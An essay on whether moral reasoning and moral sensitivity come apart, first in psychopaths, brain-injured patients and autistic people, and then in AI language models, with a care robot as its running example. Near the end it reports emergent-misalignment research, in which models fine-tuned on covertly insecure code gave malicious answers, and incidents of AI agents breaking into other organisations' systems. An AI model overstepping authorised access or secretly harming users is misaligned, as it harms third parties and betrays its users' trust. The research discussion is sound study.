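The retest is much larger and better designed than the original. But a man could sort the acts correctly just by knowing which ones other people consider moral, even if he didn't share their view. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate people's own moral standards from their knowledge of society's. Some participants said whether they personally found various actions acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

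### What the pooled studies found

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual moral judgement at only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas, such as the footbridge case that Railton gave his students, and a statistically non-significant 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning. Results varied widely between studies. Published samples averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, a difference that fell just short of significance, so the overall figure may be too high.

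The dilemmas are also an odd measure of moral deficiency. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer, although a utilitarian would consider it correct. The reasoning tests ask people to rank the considerations in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. On the most common test, people with more psychopathic traits tended to give less priority to broad ethical principles (r = −0.22).

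A smaller set of studies used a questionnaire about which concerns people consider relevant to right and wrong. People higher in psychopathy reported less concern about harm (r = −0.26) and fairness (r = −0.17), but psychopathy had no significant relation to concern about loyalty. The correlation for harm did not differ significantly from those for the other concerns.

These averages could hide a larger deficit in at least two ways. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. When its experimenters asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect the answers. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four facets of psychopathy on Hare's checklist had contrasting relations to moral decisions. A total score could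 therefore show little relation to those decisions even if each facet mattered.

All these tests also tell the participant what happened and usually who got hurt. In Rest's terms, they measure moral judgement more than moral sensitivity, and the study of dental students found that a person can be better at one than the other. A psychopathic carer might tick "wrong" beside "reveals a patient's incontinence to a guest" but never think about the guest at four o'clock, or think about the guest and not care. Many researchers have concluded that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge and behave immorally anyway, which Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe as a "puzzling dissociation". The evidence fits that conclusion fairly well, but questionnaires don't measure how much psychopaths notice when nobody has described the situation to them.

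### A patient who knew what to do

Damasio's patient Elliott appears in the scientific literature as EVR. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether the damage to his frontal lobes had destroyed his social knowledge. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, foresee the consequences of breaking social rules, work out how someone could reach a social goal, and predict how cartoon scenes would continue. They also interviewed him about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better on all the tasks.

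Outside the laboratory, EVR had lost jobs, gone bankrupt after starting a business with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. Damasio recalled in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that EVR listed plenty of sensible options in one session and then remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio proposed that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we finish thinking about them, and that EVR had lost these signals. But the laboratory tasks were also easier than real-life decisions, because EVR only had to describe options, with no deadline and nothing at stake, and the situation didn't change while he was talking.

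EVR's case shows that social knowledge and good verbal reasoning are not enough for sound conduct. As a carer, he might have explained well why the visitor mattered but then spent the afternoon deciding where to put the tablet. His case is weaker evidence that someone can be fully competent at planning and morally unresponsive, because he planned terribly and much of the harm he did was to himself.

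EVR had also acquired his social knowledge before his brain was injured in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole without apparent guilt, and unlike EVR they reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two cases are limited evidence, and early brain damage may disrupt learning in many ways. But the contrast suggests that people may need certain feelings to acquire moral knowledge even if they can keep it without them. Sentimentalists such as Rodogno could therefore accept that EVR still understood wrongness and attribute that understanding to what he had learned before his injury.

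### Nichols against the rationalists

In "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002), Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue against two forms of rationalism. The first holds that moral judgements motivate rational people by definition, as Smith claims. Nichols described to students a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that the killer really understood that it was wrong. Nichols inferred that the ordinary concept of moral judgement doesn't include this link with motivation.

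Smith could agree with the students that the killer understands, and add that he is irrational. Other philosophers deny that the killer makes a moral judgement. They say he uses "wrong" to mean something like "what people call wrong".

The second form of rationalism is the psychological claim that our capacity for moral judgement comes from our capacity to reason. Nichols replied that psychopaths reason normally but, according to Blair, fail to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. He considered several defects of reasoning that might explain this failure, including difficulty taking other people's perspectives. For each one, he argued that either psychopaths don't have it or other people who have it still draw the distinction. He concluded that psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to suffering.

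If psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, as the retest by Aharoni and colleagues suggests, then they don't have the failure that Nichols attributed to their lack of feeling. But it would also mean that more people judge correctly without caring, which is awkward for rationalists who think that moral judgement normally brings motivation with it.

### How far philosophers can rely on these data

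For years, many philosophers relied heavily on Blair's study of 10 psychopaths. In 2007, Neil Levy argued that we should excuse psychopaths from moral responsibility because, for them, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. Blair's findings can be interpreted this way, but in their answers the psychopaths treated the minor offences as if they were serious. Levy later called this account of psychopaths "highly controversial". In "Philosophers on Psychopaths" (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths accused philosophers more generally of citing the research selectively and overstating what it established.

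David Shoemaker doubts that the moral/conventional task measures moral understanding even in ordinary people. He cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who chose moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish between them in the usual way. If the task mostly measures how serious an act seems, failing it doesn't show that someone lacks moral concepts.

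Victor Kumar takes an intermediate position, that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make what he calls "proto moral judgments". In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed results from the moral/conventional task and five other tools, and concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment seem subtle. Marshall and colleagues found something similar in 2016.

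### Maibom's reply

Heidi Maibom defended rationalism in "Moral Unreason" (2005) by denying that psychopaths reason well. For a Kantian, someone who wills an end must also will the necessary means, and must not adopt ends that undermine one another. Maibom argued that psychopaths often violate these requirements. They abandon plans on impulse, persist with choices that no longer benefit them, and give up things they want for a brief advantage. If she is right, psychopaths aren't rational in the sense Kantians require, so they don't show that a rational agent could be amoral.

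Laboratory evidence for her view is mixed. Mitchell, Colledge and colleagues (2002) gave psychopathic and other participants a gambling task in which some decks of cards offer big wins but lose money over time. The psychopaths tended to choose from those decks more than the others did. An earlier study of prisoners by William Schmitt and colleagues (1999) found no such difference.

The way researchers identify psychopaths complicates the argument, because Hare's checklist includes impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term plans. A group with high scores will therefore probably contain many poor planners. Studying people who are callous and remorseless but plan well would be a better test of Maibom's view.

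Even if every psychopath planned badly, it wouldn't follow that bad planning made them amoral. Plenty of people gamble away their wages or never finish anything, yet still care about other people's feelings. Maibom needs to identify a specific defect of practical reason that psychopaths have and these people don't. Otherwise, psychopaths' bad planning and their indifference may have a common cause.

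Her reply does succeed as a defence. Nichols's argument needs people whose reasoning is normal, and the prisoners in these studies are doubtful examples.

### Kennett on autism

Jeanette Kennett made a different case for reason in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). She accepted that both psychopaths and autistic people have trouble with empathy. Yet many autistic people are conscientious and feel distressed when they learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy cannot explain what is wrong with psychopaths.

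Kennett thought that some autistic people reach moral concern by reasoning. Those who cannot sense what others feel may work it out from what people say and do, look for consistent principles, and follow them because they take reasons seriously. Kennett took this to support Kant over Hume. In her view, psychopaths lack this concern to act on reasons, including reasons about their own future.

Victoria McGeer replied in 2008 that a concern with order and consistency is itself a passion, one that is strong in many autistic people. A Humean could therefore accept Kennett's examples and still deny that reason alone moves anyone.

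A more serious problem is the assumption that autistic people lack empathy, which confuses cognitive empathy with sharing a feeling or caring about it. In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome (then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum) and 18 other adults. The adults with Asperger syndrome were worse at identifying the feelings but reported as much concern for the people. Blair had already found that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and that their bodies respond to pictures of others in distress.

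Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook argued in 2013 that the emotional difficulties people attribute to autism come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. They estimated that alexithymia affects about half of autistic people, and it also occurs in people who aren't autistic. On this view, autism itself does not reduce empathy.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, questioned in 2012 whether the difficulty lies only with autistic people. He called it a "double empathy problem" because non-autistic people also misread autistic people. An experiment by Catherine Crompton and colleagues in 2020 seemed to support him. A story passed from person to person lost more detail in groups that mixed autistic and non-autistic people than in groups of either kind alone. But only 72 people took part. When Crompton's team repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the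 mixed groups did about as well as the others. Both experiments measured communication, which is only part of empathy.

If most autistic people care when others suffer, Kennett's comparison no longer shows that people can reach moral concern without empathy. She would need examples of people who have little emotional response to others but are still conscientious, whether or not they are autistic. Some people describe themselves this way, but self-reports are weak evidence of where someone's concern came from.

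The research on autism does support a distinction between two of the care robot's faults, failing to notice humiliation and failing to care about it. A carer who finds faces hard to read might miss the man's humiliation but be mortified when someone explained it, while a psychopathic carer might predict it accurately and feel nothing. As with the robots that had different values of *w*, more information would probably help only the carer who has trouble reading faces, and it might make the psychopathic carer better at manipulating people.

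### Nerantzi on psychopaths and AI agents

Coeckelbergh called robots that follow rules without emotions "psychopathic", and newspapers have often made the same comparison. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, Nerantzi (2025) examines what the comparison could mean. She compares AI agents that choose actions to achieve goals set by people with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive, and who may do well in business and never go to prison.

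According to Nerantzi, both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and neither shares other people's feelings, though both may recognise those feelings and imitate a suitable response. Her example is a customer-service chatbot that detects anger and answers sympathetically. She also considers both instrumentally rational and compares them with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested agent of economic theory.

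She also explains where the analogy fails. Psychopaths are conscious human beings who could in principle have moral emotions, while there is not enough evidence that AI systems feel anything. A psychopath can also decide to want something else, whereas an AI agent can be autonomous in the engineer's sense, able to choose its own actions, without being able to reassess the goals it was given.

The comparison with *homo economicus* also suits psychopaths better than robots. The robot in the armchair case gained nothing by announcing the tablet. It was pursuing an aim somebody had given it for the man's benefit. A psychopath who humiliates a patient probably wants something for himself.

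Nerantzi avoids Maibom's objection by choosing subclinical psychopaths, who are supposed to plan well. However, some of her main evidence for a moral deficit comes from Blair's work with offenders, who are not the type she compares with AI. She also writes that psychopaths treat all transgressions as conventional, and quotes some who said that hitting a child was "not socially acceptable", but she doesn't mention the forced-choice retest. The evidence that psychopaths lack remorse is better than the evidence that they cannot understand moral wrongs, so the analogy is safer as a claim about feeling and motivation than as one about understanding.

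### Responsibility for harm

Nerantzi uses the analogy to compare two debates about responsibility. Those who deny that psychopaths are responsible often rely on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. They argue that recognising moral reasons takes emotional capacities that psychopaths lack, so it would be unfair to blame them. Those who hold psychopaths responsible often follow T. M. Scanlon. On his view, someone who sees no reason not to injure you has still judged that your injury doesn't count, and we can blame him for that judgement. In practice, courts generally hold psychopaths responsible too, because they ask whether an offender could reason and knew right from wrong, and psychopaths usually meet both conditions.

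Most writers on AI deny that machines are morally or criminally responsible. A minority compare them with companies, which some legal systems punish although a company has no feelings.

Nerantzi does not decide between these positions, but argues that we should be consistent. If we excuse AI agents because they lack moral emotions, we have a reason to excuse psychopaths too. Holding psychopaths responsible would mean that a lack of moral emotions isn't enough to rule out the criminal responsibility of machines. Machines might still not be responsible, because they may lack other things that responsibility requires, such as consciousness.

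This last qualification also weakens her argument from AI agents to psychopaths. She suggests that the ease with which people dismiss the responsibility of AI agents should make us reconsider how the law treats psychopaths. But people who dismiss it usually have several reasons, including that a machine cannot suffer. A judge could consistently excuse the robot because it feels nothing at all and still convict a nurse who feels no remorse.

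She also asks what punishment could mean to an agent that doesn't mind suffering, and suggests looking at economic motives instead. For a care robot, a fine would have to count as a loss in its calculations, like the complaint in the earlier example.

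## Whether reasoning and moral response come apart in AI systems

The human evidence is hard to interpret, partly because nobody can improve a psychopath's planning without changing anything else about him. Researchers can get closer to this with AI systems. They can give the same moral cases to models of very different ability, add irrelevant details to a case, or retrain a model on one narrow task and see what else changes. Most of this research is on language models, which respond in text. A care robot could use a language model to decide what to say and when, so the results suggest what faults to expect in such a robot.

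### Whether general ability predicts moral reasoning

If moral reasoning were just general reasoning applied to moral subjects, the models best at mathematics and programming should also be best at analysing moral problems. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 short scenarios. In 59% of them, a person asks an AI for advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the AI has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

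The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the test scores the reasoning. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each scenario, and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. For the armchair case, an expert might give +3 to noticing that the visitor can hear, +2 to suggesting a private reminder and −3 to recommending the announcement. Another AI model checks which criteria a response meets. Chiu and colleagues mainly scored "thinking traces", the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

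Chiu and colleagues compared 14 models' moral reasoning scores with their results in competition mathematics, programming, a broad exam of expert knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and they concluded that none of these results predicts moral reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for 14 models. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value between about −0.36 and 0.67. All 14 models were also fairly capable, which could hide a link between ability and moral reasoning that would be obvious across a wider range of models.

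The scores also depend on how much a model writes. In three of the five model families that Chiu and colleagues compared, the smallest model scored highest. They suspect that small models meet more criteria by writing out steps that larger models take without writing them down. After they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The first figure is the least impressive, because a model can avoid harmful advice by giving no advice. When experts wrote their own best answers to 30 of the cases, in about 500 words each, these scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. A thoughtful answer may make a few points well, but it loses marks for everything it leaves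 out when it is scored against a list of 20 or more criteria. The second figure therefore need not mean that a robot would miss the humiliation about half the time.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had. On 100 of the cases, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had listed, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. The gap was larger for small models. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86%, while its answers scored 54%. A long list has more chances to match an expert's point, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a robot running on such a model might well include the man's humiliation if asked to list everything that mattered, but leave it out when deciding what to do at four o'clock.

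Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. The instructions had asked for points that most good answers would include, but some criteria combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria that didn't follow the instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rewrites. This changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test. Zhu and Lazar then scored 13 models against both versions, and the average score rose from 70.9 with the original criteria to 89.3 with the revised ones.

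| Model | Experts' criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |

More general criteria are easier for everyone to meet, so the rise doesn't prove that the original marks were unfair. The similarity between the models' scores is more interesting. GPT-5.4, one of the leading models of early 2026, and Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, are less than one point apart on either version. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lower than its predecessor. Perhaps it takes little general ability to produce the considerations a moral philosopher would look for, because human writing is full of them. Or perhaps the test cannot distinguish adequate analysis from excellent analysis. The clustering of scores near 90 after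 the rewrite makes the second explanation more plausible than it was, but doesn't settle the question.

Zhu and Lazar also found that, across 100 cases, the models made 47 points about humiliation or shame that the experts left out, while the experts made 4 that the models left out. This is partly because the models made more than twice as many unmatched points overall. Even so, it would be surprising if a current language model missed the man's humiliation because it had no understanding of what humiliates people.

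*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) may give stronger evidence that greater ability does not always come with better moral judgement. Kim and Flanigan asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, more capable models were better at resisting pressure towards the wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer only 6% of the time but corrected a wrong one 21% of the time. On moral questions, ability made no difference, and the models on average followed pressure towards right and wrong answers equally often (37% each).

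However, before anyone applied pressure, the models' moral answers matched the test's labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, it will automatically follow "helpful" and "misleading" pressure at the same rate, because the labels are what distinguish the two. The equal rates may therefore reflect the questions more than the models. This objection does not undermine the finding that models with more factual knowledge were no harder to talk out of their moral answers. A robot that changed its reminder policy whenever a confident visitor objected would protect the man's privacy poorly, even if it knew a lot about medicines.

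Older results are mixed. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group that studies AI and ethics, describes two of them. In a comparison of 52 models on dilemmas for self-driving cars, larger models' choices were closer to people's. In a test of moral questions, asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 4%, although the same instruction usually helps with mathematics. Ability seems to help with some moral tasks, but nobody has found a general score that would let an engineer infer a robot's tact from its planning skill.

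### Noticing what matters amid clutter

A test case might read, "A care robot must choose between giving a reminder on time and humiliating a patient in front of his guest." Whoever wrote this case has already identified the moral conflict. The robot gets something closer to a log, in which the tablet is due, the lamp is at 60%, the man is in his armchair, the kettle is off, a second person is sitting 1.2 metres away and the window is open. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used cases like the quoted one.

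Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe how writers make moral test cases easy. The writers keep the details that plainly matter, leave out irrelevant ones such as the weather and the furniture, use verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that calls for a choice. Readers also assume that every detail included is there for a reason. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this helps.

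In the first study, six language models and a group of lay people responded to 12 vignettes from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 assessors compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of these tasks. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and four did better at identifying relevant features.

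The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that could not have been in the models' training data. Kilov and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time 586 assessors compared the responses, and three of the six models did worse than the lay people at identifying the relevant facts.

The analysis gives each model a score, β, comparing its answer with the human answer. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a β of 0 means the assessor is equally likely to prefer either one. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.35), or about 41%, that an assessor prefers its answer.

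| Model | Chance of beating the human answer, ready-made cases | Chance of beating the human answer, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

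These deficits are modest, and the comparison was hard for the models because Kilov and colleagues took each model's first answer but picked the best of several human answers to each vignette. However, they did the same in the first experiment, where the models won. The experiments differed in their assessors as well as in clutter, since most of the first group lived in North America and most of the second in Britain. The assessors often disagreed. In the second experiment, an average of 73% sided with the majority on each comparison, while random choices by eight or nine assessors would produce about 64%. They rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or these assessors didn't reward what it adds.

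The pattern across tasks is more informative than the size of the gap. In the cluttered cases, the weaker models fell behind in picking out features and, in two cases, in weighting them, but no model did significantly worse at explaining why a feature mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The robot that misses the humiliation has the same weakness, since it would reason well about the humiliation if someone pointed it out. But all six models are now out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can reason well about moral features it is poor at noticing than that current models still do.

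Irrelevant material can also change a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short anecdotes before moral questions, some about pleasant things such as a picnic and others about unpleasant things such as a foul smell. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, unpleasant anecdotes reduced the probability of choosing the decent action by over 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

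Much of this drop came from adding any text at all rather than from a bad mood, since pleasant and neutral anecdotes also lowered the same model's scores. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but didn't remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help.

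Shaw and colleagues found a possible explanation in the reasoning of another small model, Qwen3-4B. After an anecdote about a dirty roommate, it suggested that the user might be in a bad mood and worked out what such a person was likely to do. The model had treated a question about what should happen as one about what would happen next. A care robot that made this mistake might read a log full of bad-tempered exchanges, correctly predict that a human carer would have stopped being tactful by then, and stop being tactful itself.

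Kilov and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2026 with MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases that cover many kinds of moral concern in personal, professional and public life. They added three kinds of clutter: the anecdotes Shaw and colleagues had used, irrelevant details, and earlier chats on unrelated subjects. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the clutter. A model that is sensitive to what matters should list the same features both times.

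To compare the lists without a human or AI judge, Kilov and colleagues used a program that converts each feature into a row of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get similar rows. For every feature on one list, they found the closest match on the other, and they averaged these similarities. Identical features would score 1, but even unrelated features score well above 0, so they calculated a floor for each model by comparing its lists for pairs of unrelated cases. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Lists for cluttered and uncluttered versions of the same case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, and every model's scores stayed well above its floor with every kind of clutter.

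Kilov and colleagues note that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that listed "honesty, fairness, harm" for every case would be stable without being sensitive. The number of features that models listed often changed with the clutter. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content differently, but they can't rule out that some of the changes were moral ones. They also warn that analysing a text is not the same as acting well.

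Averaging makes the second caveat more serious. Suppose a robot's uncluttered list for the armchair case has ten features, and clutter makes it drop only the fact that the visitor would learn about the man's condition. If the other nine features have matches with a similarity of 0.88 and the dropped feature's closest match scores 0.61, about the average floor, the overall similarity is (9 × 0.88 + 0.61)/10, or 0.85. The robot would score near the top of the range that Kilov and colleagues report, even though it missed the one feature that mattered.

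Kilov and colleagues rejected vignettes with too few morally charged words and preferred those that expressed a moral concern most clearly. They added irrelevant details around these words but left the original case intact. The second experiment of 2025 had removed morally charged language, so it tested whether models could recognize moral significance that nobody had put into words. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, even setting aside the year of progress between their models. Current models seem good at keeping track of a moral point that someone has stated, but it is less certain whether they would find an unstated one in a robot's log.

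MORPH-1K provides some evidence that moral sensitivity requires a minimum of general ability. As a check on their method, Kilov and colleagues ran the test on a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. With some kinds of clutter, its lists for the same case were about as dissimilar as lists for unrelated cases. This supports the modest claim that an agent needs enough competence about the matter at hand, but it doesn't suggest that more ability beyond that brings more sensitivity.

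A morally sensitive agent should ignore irrelevant details but respond to relevant ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this in 22 models using dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points.

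Such a shift may be reasonable if the prompt adds a new consideration, as it arguably does when the hostages are one's own family. But if killing the leader is the only way to save the hostages, adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life" mostly repeats the dilemma. This version moved the models most on average, but in a survey of 132 people it moved them least, and the family version moved them most. A model that gives a consideration more weight because the prompt repeats it could discount the man's humiliation for a trivial reason, for example because the medication schedule includes the line "to prevent a distressing accident" but doesn't mention his dignity.

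Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their answers in the same circumstances as people did. Sauter and Schirmer found that OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, matched people's answers on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts followed theirs fairly closely in two of the three versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 50% of the original answers, but its shifts in the family version were almost unrelated to people's. The survey had only 20 dilemmas, so these figures are rough, but they are another reason to vary the scene when testing a care robot.

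### Whether correct analysis governs action

Even a model that can analyse the armchair case perfectly might make the announcement when running the medication schedule. Researchers have looked for such gaps between the values models state and the choices they make.

In a 2024 study that MINT Lab describes, researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how much various moral values mattered and then had them judge concrete cases. The models' stated values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17% to 38% in people. The link between stated values and judgements was therefore weak in people too.

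Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined newer models using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had AI judges classify over 600 responses. The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where only about 20% of adults' reasoning falls. The level hardly varied from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

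In most of the models, the choice fitted the reasoning. But some models, most notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-minded justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages of Kohlberg's scale. These models seem to resemble the robot that fails to act on its reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can defend either choice in his dilemmas, so it is doubtful that a choice itself can be assigned a stage. Kasat and colleagues also treated the models' statements about what to do as actions.

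Kasat and colleagues found the smallest gaps in the largest models trained specifically to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Other findings suggest that more capable models behave better. GPT-4.1 was harder to distract than the small models that Shaw and colleagues tested. Sauter and Schirmer found that most developers' newer models kept more firmly to moral rules in the original dilemmas, and that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also less affected by changes in context. But developers who make their models more capable usually also work more on how those models behave. These comparisons can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of greater ability, so they give little reason to expect better conduct from ability alone.

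Differences between leading models suggest that training, and developers' decisions about how a model should behave, have a large effect on what it does. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports a test in which users asked models to do things that would break a moral duty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests and was especially reluctant to be dishonest. Anthropic's published principles for Claude require standards of honesty substantially higher than most people's. At the other extreme, xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on the ethics. Three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, scored the responses. Refusing is also not always the better response, since a tactful carer might let a guest wrongly believe that a tablet was for blood pressure.

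Researchers can also alter a model's moral outlook after training. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's internal processing to make its reasoning more utilitarian or more focused on duties. On one set of everyday dilemmas, the measured share of utilitarian reasoning went from 1.2% at one end of the adjustment range to 94.6% at the other. Performance on general tests stayed largely intact, with noticeable drops only near the duty-focused end in two of the models, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B. These are small, old models, and both outlooks are respectable. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model's ability to work things out were mostly separate from how it weighs what it finds, as *w* is separate from the care robot's predictions.

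In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. None of the examples was about ethics or how AI should treat people. But when the researchers asked the retrained model a selection of open questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

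A control experiment used examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class and the assistant supplied it. Training on these examples had no comparable effect, although the code was just as insecure. So the malice seems to have come from learning to behave like an assistant that secretly harms the people it works for, rather than from learning to write bad code.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect in other ways. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, while 99% were coherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the change partly to a pattern of internal activity that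 is also strong when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. They found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

Nothing suggests that the models became malicious because they could no longer reason, although coherence is a low standard of ability and retraining may have removed some skills that these questions didn't test. Such a case is possible under the orthogonality thesis, and a small amount of training was enough to produce it. The spread from one kind of wrongdoing to others also somewhat supports McDowell's idea that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity, at least as a description of how language models generalise.

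The practical danger for the care robot is that an engineer could lower *w* without changing anything related to privacy. To increase sales, a company might fine-tune its robot on conversations in which sales assistants talk confused customers into buying extended warranties, then check that the robot still gets doses and times right. Even if it passes, the robot may have learned to give less weight to the interests of the people it talks to. It might then predict the man's humiliation as accurately as before and make the announcement anyway.

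Some of the most capable AI systems have already acted beyond what anyone authorised. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI confirmed in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Breaking into a well-run company's computers takes a good deal of accurate inference and planning, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the incidents. If asked, the agents could probably have said that the systems belonged to somebody else. They may have failed to consider this while working, like the small models that listed a consideration when asked for a list but left it out of their advice, or they may have considered it and given it too little weight. The incidents don't establish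 that more capable agents overstep more often, because that would require knowing how many comparable tasks both they and weaker agents completed within their limits. But a weak agent that ignored the same limits would probably have failed to break in.

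## Designing robots for morally sensitive settings

The more an agent can do on its own, the more harm it can do by overlooking something. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen compared machines by their autonomy, meaning what they can do by themselves, and their ethical sensitivity, meaning how far they can take morally relevant facts into account. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has plenty of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has some sensitivity but no power to act. Wallach and Allen argued that designers who increase a machine's autonomy should also increase its sensitivity.

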